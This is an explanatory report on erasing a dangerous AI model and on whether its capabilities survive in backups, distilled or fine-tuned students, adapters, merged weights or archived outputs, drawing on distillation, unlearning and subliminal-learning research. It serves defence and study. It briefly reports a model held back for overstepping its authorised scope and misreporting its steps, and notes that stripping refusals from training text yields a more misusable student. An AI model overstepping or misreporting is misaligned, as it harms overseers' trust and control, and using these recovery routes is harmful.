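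Breaking the encryption isn't a realistic way to restore the model. According to BitRaser, the final NIST guidelines set a minimum strength of 128 bits, which means about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Someone guessing keys would have to try about 1.7 × 10³⁸ of them on average. The example model from the previous section took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Even if each guess took only one operation, finding the key would take more than 300 billion times as many operations as training the model again.

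Future quantum computers could reduce that margin. Connolly notes that the final guidelines add a caution about quantum computing and data that stays sensitive for a long time. A developer can largely avoid this problem by using a 256-bit key, which the best known quantum search method would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find, compared with 2⁶⁴ for a 128-bit key.

Destroying the key on a drive that encrypts everything it stores takes a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard. Cloud key services are deliberately slower, because a customer who destroys the wrong key loses all the data encrypted with it. Amazon's service has long imposed a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Nobody can use the key during that period, but an administrator, or a thief with administrator access, can cancel the deletion.

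### One key per model or one per bucket

A developer can use this method freely only if the key protects nothing the developer wants to keep. Suppose a bucket contains 2,800 TB of checkpoints from model A, which the developer has decided to delete. It also contains 1,200 TB of other material, including training data and the weights of model B, which customers use every day.

If one wrapping key protects the whole bucket, the developer first has to copy the other material (1,200 TB) elsewhere under a new key, which takes about 33 hours at 10 gigabytes per second. It then checks the copy and destroys the old key. It also loses every old backup of model B and the training data, because the same key protected those.

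The larger danger is that the developer copies model A's final weights by mistake. A 2 TB file containing them would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the copied material. If the file has an unhelpful name and the developer copies it with the rest, it survives under the new key. Restoring the model would then cost almost nothing, even though the developer has correctly erased nearly all of the 2,800 TB.

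Suppose instead that each model lineage has had its own wrapping key from the start. The developer stops everything that uses model A and destroys A's key. It doesn't have to move any files, and model B and its backups still work.

| | One key for the bucket | One key per lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Data to copy before destroying the key | 1,200 TB | none |
| Old backups of model B | unreadable | still usable |
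| Forgotten backups of model A | unreadable | unreadable |
| Most likely mistake | rescuing a file from model A | having saved a file from model A under another key |

With a lineage key, software sorts each file when saving it, which is easier to do correctly because the training job's model is known at that point. But if a product team fine-tunes model A and saves the result under the team's own key, destroying A's key leaves the fine-tuned version intact. To prevent this, the storage system would have to choose the key automatically, based on which weights a job loaded, and block saving the results under any other key.

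A developer can also encrypt different parts of a model's lineage with different keys, then encrypt those keys with a master key. Destroying the master key erases the whole lineage, while destroying one of the other keys erases only the part it encrypts. For example, if the first and second halves of pretraining had separate keys, a developer could erase the final model and later checkpoints but keep the early checkpoints for research, provided the early ones lacked the dangerous capability.

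The main objection to lineage keys is that accidentally losing one would destroy a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to back the key up, but every backup is another copy to find and destroy later. One compromise is to split the key into five shares, held by different people, so that any three shares can rebuild it. The developer can then lose two shares without losing the model. To erase the model, the developer has to destroy at least three shares, as well as the working key in the security module.

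### Which copies the key can't reach

Destroying a key does nothing to weights that exist somewhere in unencrypted form, or that somebody has encrypted again under a different key. For model A, with a lineage key, the result would be roughly this:

| Copy | Unreadable once the key is gone? | What else the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoints, replicas and old versions | yes | nothing |
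| Encrypted backups, including locked ones | yes, unless a copy of the key survives | destroy every copy of the key |
| Pieces of the model on machines' local drives | only if the software encrypted them under this key | purge or destroy the drives |
| Weights in accelerator memory | no | stop the jobs and cut the power |
| Crash dumps and unencrypted exports | no | find and erase them |
| Copies under an outside partner's key | no | get the partner to erase them |

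If a local drive is encrypted only after weights are saved to it, deleting the encryption key may not destroy every copy. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if sensitive data was on a device before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it was. When software encrypts an existing file on flash memory, the drive writes the encrypted version to new pages and may leave the readable original in the old ones.

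Copies of the key are also easy to miss. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that encryption software often stores keys in ordinary files, which may end up in backups. Some organisations place keys in escrow, where a third party holds a copy for emergencies. When a developer replaces a wrapping key, the old one can remain in storage so that the system can still open old backups, and the developer then has to destroy both. If a server wrote a decrypted data key to a log file, anyone who finds that key can decrypt the weights without the wrapping key.

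Even when every copy of the key in the security module is gone, the developer may have to trust the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to assume that drive makers would erase keys properly, because they had found bugs in other erase commands and could not check by taking a drive apart. They pointed to a method called SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block of flash, so an inspector can at least confirm that the flash was erased. A developer that controls the hardware can do both to protect against a mistake in either step.

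The most immediate problem with destroying the encryption key is that it doesn't erase weights already loaded in memory. Accelerators such as GPUs normally need decrypted weights to do their calculations, and a server needs the key only while it loads them. Machines already serving the model can therefore keep answering users after the key is destroyed. An administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could also copy the weights from memory to a new unencrypted file. Before relying on the key's destruction, the developer has to stop every job that uses the model and prevent new ones from starting.

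Stopping a job may not clear the memory it used, since old contents can remain until another program overwrites them. Cutting the power is more reliable because accelerators keep weights in a form of DRAM, memory that needs power to hold its contents. The data doesn't disappear instantly, however. Wei and colleagues cite "cold boot" attacks, in which researchers recovered data from DRAM after switching it off. Such attacks need physical access very soon after shutdown, though cooling the chips gives the attacker more time. A developer that overwrites the memory, turns the machines off and guards them for several minutes should face little risk from these attacks.

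## Do distilled and fine-tuned models keep the deleted model's capabilities?

Destroying a model's files or keys does not affect models already made from it, and these often keep most of the original's abilities. A fine-tuned model usually keeps them, sometimes even when it no longer shows them. A distilled model can nearly match the original on one task but be useless for another.

### How a student learns from its teacher

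Ordinary training compares a model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next in a real text. After "The capital of Australia is", that token is "Canberra". In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives every possible token, perhaps a little for "Sydney", less for "Melbourne" and almost nothing for "carrot". The student therefore also learns which wrong answers are more plausible than others.

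Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and added a setting called temperature, written τ. It divides each logit before the model turns the logits into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a / τ) ÷ Σ_b exp(z_b / τ)

Here z_a is the logit for token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the only three candidates have logits of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent at τ = 1, and about 77, 17 and 6 per cent at τ = 2. The less likely tokens therefore have more influence on the student's training at the higher temperature.

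The student then adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

distillation loss = −τ² × Σ_a p_a × log q_a

The teacher's probabilities are p_a and the student's are q_a, both at the same temperature. The loss is lowest when the two sets match. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal by roughly τ², and multiplying by τ² restores it. Developers can also mix in the ordinary loss on real text:

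total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

With λ = 1, the student learns only from the teacher. After training, it runs at the normal temperature of 1.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The large teacher network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's outputs.

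Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's logits, which companies rarely give outsiders in full. A simpler method fine-tunes the student on answers the teacher writes. The student learns only from the tokens the teacher chose, but the two models can have different vocabularies, and anyone who can use the teacher can collect its answers. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes.

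### What DeepSeek's students kept

The first well-documented case for reasoning models is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe fine-tuning six smaller models on 800,000 samples, generated with R1. The students were existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families. These are the percentages that R1 and its students got right on a single attempt:

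| Model | Weights | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
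| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student had about 5 per cent as many weights as R1, but its scores on these tests were 87 to 91 per cent of R1's. The smallest student did much worse, especially at programming. Its science score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

These scores probably understate what someone could do with the students. DeepSeek didn't train them with reinforcement learning, which Guo and colleagues thought could improve them substantially. The 7-billion-weight student's AIME score also rose from 55.5 to 83.3 per cent when the researchers had it answer each problem 64 times and took its most common answer. That is higher than R1's score on a single attempt, although R1 reached 86.7 per cent with the same kind of voting. Repeated attempts could also help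 a hacker who can see whether an attack has worked, but they would be less useful to someone designing a pathogen, who can't easily check each design.

The students' scores also reflect their own earlier training, so they don't show how much came from R1. For comparison, DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-weight Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's answers. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 40.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled version scored 72.6 and 57.2 per cent. Training on R1's text evidently gave the student abilities that it couldn't easily have gained from reinforcement learning alone.

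If DeepSeek had deleted R1 to get rid of its mathematical ability, the larger distilled models would still have had most of that ability. DeepSeek could have erased its own copies of those models too, but it had published R1 and all six distilled models, so other people's copies would have remained.

### Separating what came from the teacher

A better measure of transfer takes account of what the student could do before distillation:

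share recovered = (student's score after − score before) ÷ (teacher's score − student's score before)

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports this figure for one small student that learned separately from three teachers. The scores are averages over 100 competition maths problems from three contests, weighted equally by contest, with 256 attempts at each problem:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after | Share recovered |
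|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 60.5 | 41.6 | 56.6 | 80% |
| Skywork | 71.1 | 41.6 | 49.4 | 26% |
| R1-7B | 62.0 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 9% |

The weakest teacher produced the best student. R1-7B was slightly better than JustRL at solving the problems, but the student learned almost nothing from R1-7B. So even a developer that knows exactly how strong a teacher was can't estimate from that alone what the student kept.

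The R1-7B row also shows that raw scores can overstate what a student gained from its teacher. The student scored 67 per cent as high as its teacher before distillation and 70 per cent as high afterwards, so distillation added little. The share recovered is the right measure of what the teacher passed on. But the raw score matters more for deciding whether a student is safe to keep, because an ability is equally dangerous wherever it came from.

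Some of the gain may be greater reliability rather than new ability. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that distillation raised a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in one attempt from 4.2 to 12.0 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 70.0 per cent of the problems at least once and the distilled model only 53.3 per cent, so distillation had apparently narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

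*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports something similar for other small students. Distillation raised their average single-attempt scores, but never above the share of problems that the same student could already solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. The one exception to the narrowing was on AIME 2026, the hardest test, where a student with 4 billion weights clearly outscored its original version when both had many attempts. A larger student may be able to learn things that a very small one can't, but one result on one contest is weak evidence for this.

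Small students are also improving. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a student with 4 billion weights scored 88.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025. A year earlier, R1 had scored 79.8 and 75 per cent on the same tests with more than 160 times as many weights. This suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a small student is harmless. It doesn't measure what R1 passed on, because the sampling settings differed and R1 wasn't necessarily the teacher.

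All of these tests measure maths, science or programming. Developers don't seem to publish teacher and student scores side by side for dangerous abilities, so any estimate of how well those abilities transfer is largely a guess based on tests like these.

### Student size, data and teacher quality

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the most systematic study of how these factors interact. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Nearly all the comparisons used pure distillation, with λ = 1 and τ = 1. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss on new text:

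L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the brackets are positive constants estimated from the experiments. As the student gets larger and trains on more tokens, the bracketed part shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

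The factor g describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d and f are also fitted constants. When the teacher improves, L_T falls, which helps the student, but g rises. Past a certain point, the rise in g outweighs the benefit, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

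The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1 per cent. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with the same loss as a large one would produce an equally good student.

A student's size alone doesn't determine how much of the teacher's ability it can keep. A smaller student trained on a huge number of tokens may be closer to its teacher than a larger one trained briefly. A developer deleting a model should therefore consider both size and the number of training tokens when deciding which students to examine first. It should also examine students of medium-strength versions of the deleted model, because the strongest version may not have been the best teacher.

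Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training below a compute budget that grows with the student's size, provided that the teacher already exists or will have other uses. With enough data and computation, ordinary training always does as well. A company that has just trained a large model for its customers already has such a teacher, and it has a strong commercial reason to make cheaper students. A valuable model is therefore likely to have several students.

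The formula predicts average loss on web text, which may hardly change when a student model gains or loses one dangerous skill. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the formula covers only distillation during pretraining. It may not apply to fine-tuning on 800,000 worked solutions, as DeepSeek did.

### Abilities that the teacher doesn't show

A student model can also fail to inherit an ability because the teacher never displayed it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with a 100-million-parameter model they had trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, using Korean as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. They also trained an "oracle", a model with the same architecture, on only the English text.

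They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle, so both appeared to know no Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the former bilingual model learned much faster than the other student, which learned at about the same rate as the oracle. The bilingual model had evidently kept some of its Korean in its weights even though its outputs no longer showed it.

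A developer with a dangerous model has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearning, which suppresses a chosen ability in an existing model. For example, they trained the bilingual model to assign equal probability to every token on Korean text, while predicting English as before. Then they distilled this suppressed model into a student with random weights. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

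The same pattern appeared when unlearning suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The student's resistance to relearning depended on how well the teacher's unlearning had worked. One method left a teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. Its student was less resistant to relearning than the student of a teacher that scored 80 and 1.3 per cent.

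Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights and then repaired them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

At α = 0 the weights stay the same, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage to the weights made the ability harder to recover but took longer to repair. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted recovery of the ability as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, but still needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining would take. A developer could use the method to produce a safer replacement before deleting the original.

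The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a light version of the method to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, and tested it on questions related to biological weapons and hacking. The model became harder to retrain but lost 4.88 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspected that they had done too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model was originally trained on.

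### Leaving out the dangerous examples

Distilling an ordinary teacher on harmless material may not give the same protection. In a digit-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set, then tested the student on 1,010 images of 3s. It got 133 wrong. Most of the errors came from a single number in the network that made "3" too unlikely an answer. After the researchers raised that number, the student got only 14 wrong, or 98.6 per cent right.

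The student had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. The teacher gives a 2 with a certain shape a slightly higher probability of being a 3, and thousands of such examples together show fairly well what a 3 looks like. In a more extreme test, a student trained only on 7s and 8s recognised about 87 per cent of all the test digits after a similar correction.

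Lee and colleagues' student models had no such hints because their teacher's responses to Korean text were uninformative. Using a teacher that can't answer dangerous questions is different from hiding those questions from the student. The leak may be much smaller in practice, since a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens and knowledge of virology has less in common with everyday chat than a 3 has with an 8. Still, a developer that distilled a full set of probabilities can't rule out a leak just because the training set contained nothing dangerous. Text samples carry less information per token, but they can also pass on some hidden traits, as the next section explains.

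Safety training doesn't settle the matter either. A teacher that refuses to help with an attack shows the student a refusal, but it may show the same student how to find software flaws when a programmer asks for help. Many dangerous abilities consist largely of ordinary skills like this one. Suppose a developer deletes a model because it can break into computer networks. Going by the experiments above, its students might differ like this:

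| What the student learned from | How much of the teacher's hacking ability it probably kept |
|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities on a wide range of text and code | much of it, if the student is large and trained for long enough |
| The teacher's solutions to programming and security problems | much of it |
| The teacher's replies to customers of an airline | little |
| The probabilities of a teacher after successful unlearning, starting from random weights | very little |

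These are reasons to test some students before others, but they don't replace the tests. The airline student, for example, may have started as a general-purpose model that could already hack. Its hacking ability would then not come from the deleted model, so keeping the student might meet the no-cheap-rebuild standard but would fail the no-capability standard.

Some models may have learned from another model's outputs without any record of it. Guo and colleagues noticed that the web pages they used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They thought the base model might have learned from these answers indirectly, although DeepSeek hadn't added them on purpose.

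### Versions that share the original's weights

A fine-tuned version of the deleted model deserves more suspicion than a student with its own weights. If it fails a test for the dangerous ability, fine-tuning may have removed the ability or only hidden it, as with the bilingual model in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A developer that wants to keep the fine-tuned version should try to restore the ability with a short training run, and give the same training to a similar model that never had it. If the fine-tuned version learns much faster, it has probably kept part of the ability.

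DeepSeek's own development process shows how similar these relatives can be. R1 has the same pretrained base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, as an ordinary chat model called V3 and an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek also made three intermediate versions on the way to R1, which it named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Guo and colleagues published scores for all of them:

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
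|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1 Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| R1 Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| R1 Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Deleting R1 alone would remove almost none of the capability these tests measure, because Dev3 scores within two percentage points of R1 on all three and R1-Zero scores higher on science. The last stage of training mainly made R1 more pleasant to use, which would matter little to a thief who wanted its scientific knowledge. On ArenaHard, a test of how well a model answers general requests, Dev3 scored 75.6 and R1 scored 92.3.

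V3-Base is further from R1, but someone who had it would still avoid most of the work, because they wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. It scored 87.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with R1's 90.8. The remaining training would still be substantial. R1-Zero started from V3-Base, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, each using 512 sampled answers, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

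To decide how much to delete, a developer has to trace the model's lineage back to the most recent ancestor from which the dangerous ability would be hard to recover. The developer can keep that ancestor and anything that branched off before the ability appeared, but has to treat every later version, including rejected ones, as a possible copy. If the ability comes mostly from pretraining, as broad scientific knowledge does, the ancestor may be an early pretraining checkpoint, and deleting everything after it would remove all of the developer's current products. This gives the developer a strong reason to define the dangerous model narrowly.

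### Adapters and merged models

Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. They train a small add-on, called an adapter, and store it separately. In the common low-rank method, the new weights are

W′ = W + B × A

where W is a large grid of original weights, and B and A are two much thinner grids. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it has 64 million numbers. If B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, together they have 256,000, or 0.4 per cent as many.

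An adapter is nearly useless without its base model, so erasing every copy of the base also disables its adapters. If the base is a public model, the adapter has to be deleted separately. A team might have trained it on the deleted model's answers to give the public model the dangerous skill. The file is small enough to email or leave in a project folder, and anyone who has it can combine it with a fresh download of the base.

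Adapters can also make it possible to recover the original weights. Engineers often add B × A to W permanently and save W′ as an ordinary model. If the developer then deletes W but keeps W′ and the adapter, anyone who has both can compute

W = W′ − B × A

The result differs from the original only by small rounding errors, and the calculation takes almost no computing power.

The same is true of merged models, which engineers make by averaging the weights of two or more models from the same base. If M is an equal mixture of a deleted model X and a surviving model Y, then M = (X + Y) ÷ 2, and so

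X = 2M − Y

A person who has M and Y, and knows the proportions, can therefore rebuild a close copy of X. Neither file has to be dangerous by itself, so a developer could test them separately and find nothing alarming, even though X could be restored with almost no effort. To prevent this, the developer has to erase either M or every copy of Y. Erasing M is usually easier, because Y may be a product that customers use.

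### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies often keep models they decide not to release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which steps it had or hadn't taken.

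This was a cancelled release, and neither outlet reports that OpenAI deleted anything. Neither mentions the base model, so the claim that OpenAI kept it for further training is unconfirmed. Mother Jones reports that the company would continue training only after improving its safeguards, but doesn't say which models it would train.

Keeping the base would make commercial sense. The faults that Jain described concern how the model behaves, which developers shape mainly in post-training, so OpenAI could change that stage without repeating the pretraining. But if OpenAI had cancelled the release because of a dangerous capability and deleted only GPT-6.1 Astra's final weights, keeping the base would be a problem, because the capability could be recovered from it with relatively little compute. If GPT-6 Astra came from the same base, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed, it might already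 have much of the same capability.

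## Can the capabilities be recovered from text the deleted model generated?

Training another model on text that the deleted model generated can recover some of the deleted model's capabilities. How much it recovers depends on what the text covers and how capable the other model already is. Strong base models are now free to download, so the same archive of text can recover far more than it could a few years ago.

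A developer's archives typically include synthetic training sets, customer logs and agent transcripts. An agent transcript records a task, each action the model took with its tools, and the result. Customers also keep copies of many of their exchanges and post some on the web.

The developer's copies of the model's text are often the most useful for recovering its capabilities. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and some companies hide most of it from users. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. If the developer's internal logs contain the full working, it should erase those logs first.

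### Imitating ChatGPT from public text

In early 2023, many people in the technology industry thought that anyone could match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. The researchers gathered about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's output from a sharing website, an existing dataset and public chat servers. They didn't need OpenAI's service to collect these examples, so someone could do the same after a model was deleted.

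The students looked impressive at first. About 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and judged roughly 70 per cent of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

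| Training text | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix mainly taught the student models to sound like ChatGPT. The share of their answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent, and raters without expert knowledge often missed the errors.

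The targeted set worked much better, though it had only about 6,000 examples. By the measure in the previous section, the larger student recovered 64 per cent of the gap between its base model and ChatGPT, and the smaller one 36 per cent. An archive's size is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A few thousand answers on virology might add more to a student's knowledge of the subject than millions of conversations about recipes and travel.

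### A thousand worked solutions

Two years later, a much smaller set of text produced large gains. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, answer them with its reasoning written out. They then chose 1,000 examples by quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The table compares this with other choices of training text, in per cent correct:

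| Training examples | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier competition maths (MATH500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen carefully | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The student solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 after, while Gemini solved 18. The student solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. With so few problems, a difference of one or two means little, but the rise from 8 to 15 is hard to attribute to chance.

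Training on the 1,000 chosen examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours, which is still relatively little compute. A developer therefore gains little by erasing the chosen examples if it keeps the larger pool, since someone could train on the whole pool or choose again. A developer could also easily erase the pool but miss the chosen examples. At 10,000 tokens each, 1,000 examples would take up about 40 megabytes, so a search for large files would miss them.

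Errors in the text didn't prevent the gains. An automated grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the chosen solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones to teach the student the process of reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume a log is harmless just because it contains many mistakes.

### Why the results differ

The main difference between the experiments is probably the base model. Qwen could already solve 84 per cent of the MATH500 problems before it was trained on any of Gemini's output. Muennighoff and colleagues think that its pretraining had included large amounts of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an ability it already had. Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar view, that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge from pretraining and adds little new knowledge. Their base models had learned less in pretraining, and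 using larger ones improved the results far more than adding ChatGPT text did.

Gemini's examples also showed how to work through a problem, which a student model can apply to other problems, whereas an answer to a factual question supplies one fact. Most of the training questions in the maths experiment resembled the test questions, so it was closer to Gudibande and colleagues' targeted test than to their broad one.

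Researchers disagree about how far such training generalises. Critics argue that student models memorise fixed patterns of reasoning, according to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), although some models trained on small datasets have also improved in other subjects.

Newer evidence supports broad transfer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training text contained little on those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which it says improves performance on nearly every task. This fits the view that fine-tuning activates existing knowledge, since a base model may contain a good deal of biological knowledge but reason about it badly. Anthropic gave no scores, dataset sizes or model names, so outsiders can't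 tell how large the effect was. It also has a commercial interest in discouraging rivals from copying Claude.

If this explanation is right, the same archive can become more dangerous as public models improve. A base model may lack the knowledge to benefit from the text today, but its successor next year may have it. Eventually public models may match the deleted one without its text, which would make the archive irrelevant.

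### How much text is enough

Compute is rarely the obstacle. Suppose someone has 16 million exchanges averaging 1,000 tokens each, or 16 billion tokens in all. As text, this takes up about 64 gigabytes. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the archive with a public model of 100 billion weights needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10²² FLOP

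That is 0.002 per cent of the compute used to train the example model in earlier sections. A group with 1,000 of the same GPUs could do it in about seven hours.

Restoration costs that little only if the student acquires the dangerous capability. If it doesn't, more passes through the same text may not help, and the cheapest way to restore the capability might cost nearly as much as the original training. The archive is also too small to replace pretraining. Its 16 billion tokens are about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak base model would take a dataset close to the size of those used for pretraining.

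No fixed number of examples is safe to keep. A thousand greatly improved a strong base model at competition maths, while 87,000 added no factual knowledge to a weak one. DeepSeek's student model, which was the same size as the strong one and trained on 800,000 samples, did even better on AIME, but it also had a better teacher, so the larger dataset does not explain all of the difference.

### Losing the teacher

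Deleting the model does make recovery harder, because nobody can ask it anything new. If the archive has no examples of a particular kind of attack, the developer of a student model can't request them. Gudibande and colleagues could make such requests of ChatGPT, which they asked for questions and answers in the style of their test. On-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's scores, also becomes impossible.

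Companies that copy other models evidently value live access to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax to collect Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria to guide reinforcement learning. An archive of a deleted model's grades can't supply grades for a new student model's answers.

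A different model can sometimes replace the deleted one as a teacher. For tasks whose results software can check, such as finding a flaw in a program, the student model can also practise without a teacher. Agent transcripts are especially useful for this because they preserve the tasks as well as the answers. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct programmers' working environments from saved sessions. After a deletion, someone could try the same with another capable model, then train a student in the reconstructed environments. This would help less with biological work, where answers are hard to check.

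A student model trained on old transcripts may also be easier to misuse than its teacher was. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students learned to refuse some requests, as ChatGPT does, because the training text included refusals. Someone who wants a dangerous student can leave the refusals out of that text. Many companies also block dangerous requests with separate software, which the student can't learn from transcripts.

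### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer might want to keep a synthetic dataset after removing everything related to the dangerous capability. Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that filtering by content can miss some of what a model passes on.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preference from text that never mentions it. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. This generally happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

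One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so making "cat" more likely also slightly changes the probabilities of some numbers. A student model with the same base has the same links, so learning those number probabilities also makes "cat" more likely. Training on the numbers would not have this effect on a student with a different base, because its links would be different.

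Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is real but fragile in open models. They trained students on 10,000 filtered number sequences using LoRA, the low-rank adapter method described in the previous section. They varied the adapter's rank, which is the width of its two thin grids of numbers (16 in the earlier example), then asked the students 50 different questions 100 times each.

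A Qwen model with 7 billion weights initially mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. Training an adapter of rank 32 raised this to 50.4 per cent, but an adapter of rank 512 raised it to only 10.3 per cent. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

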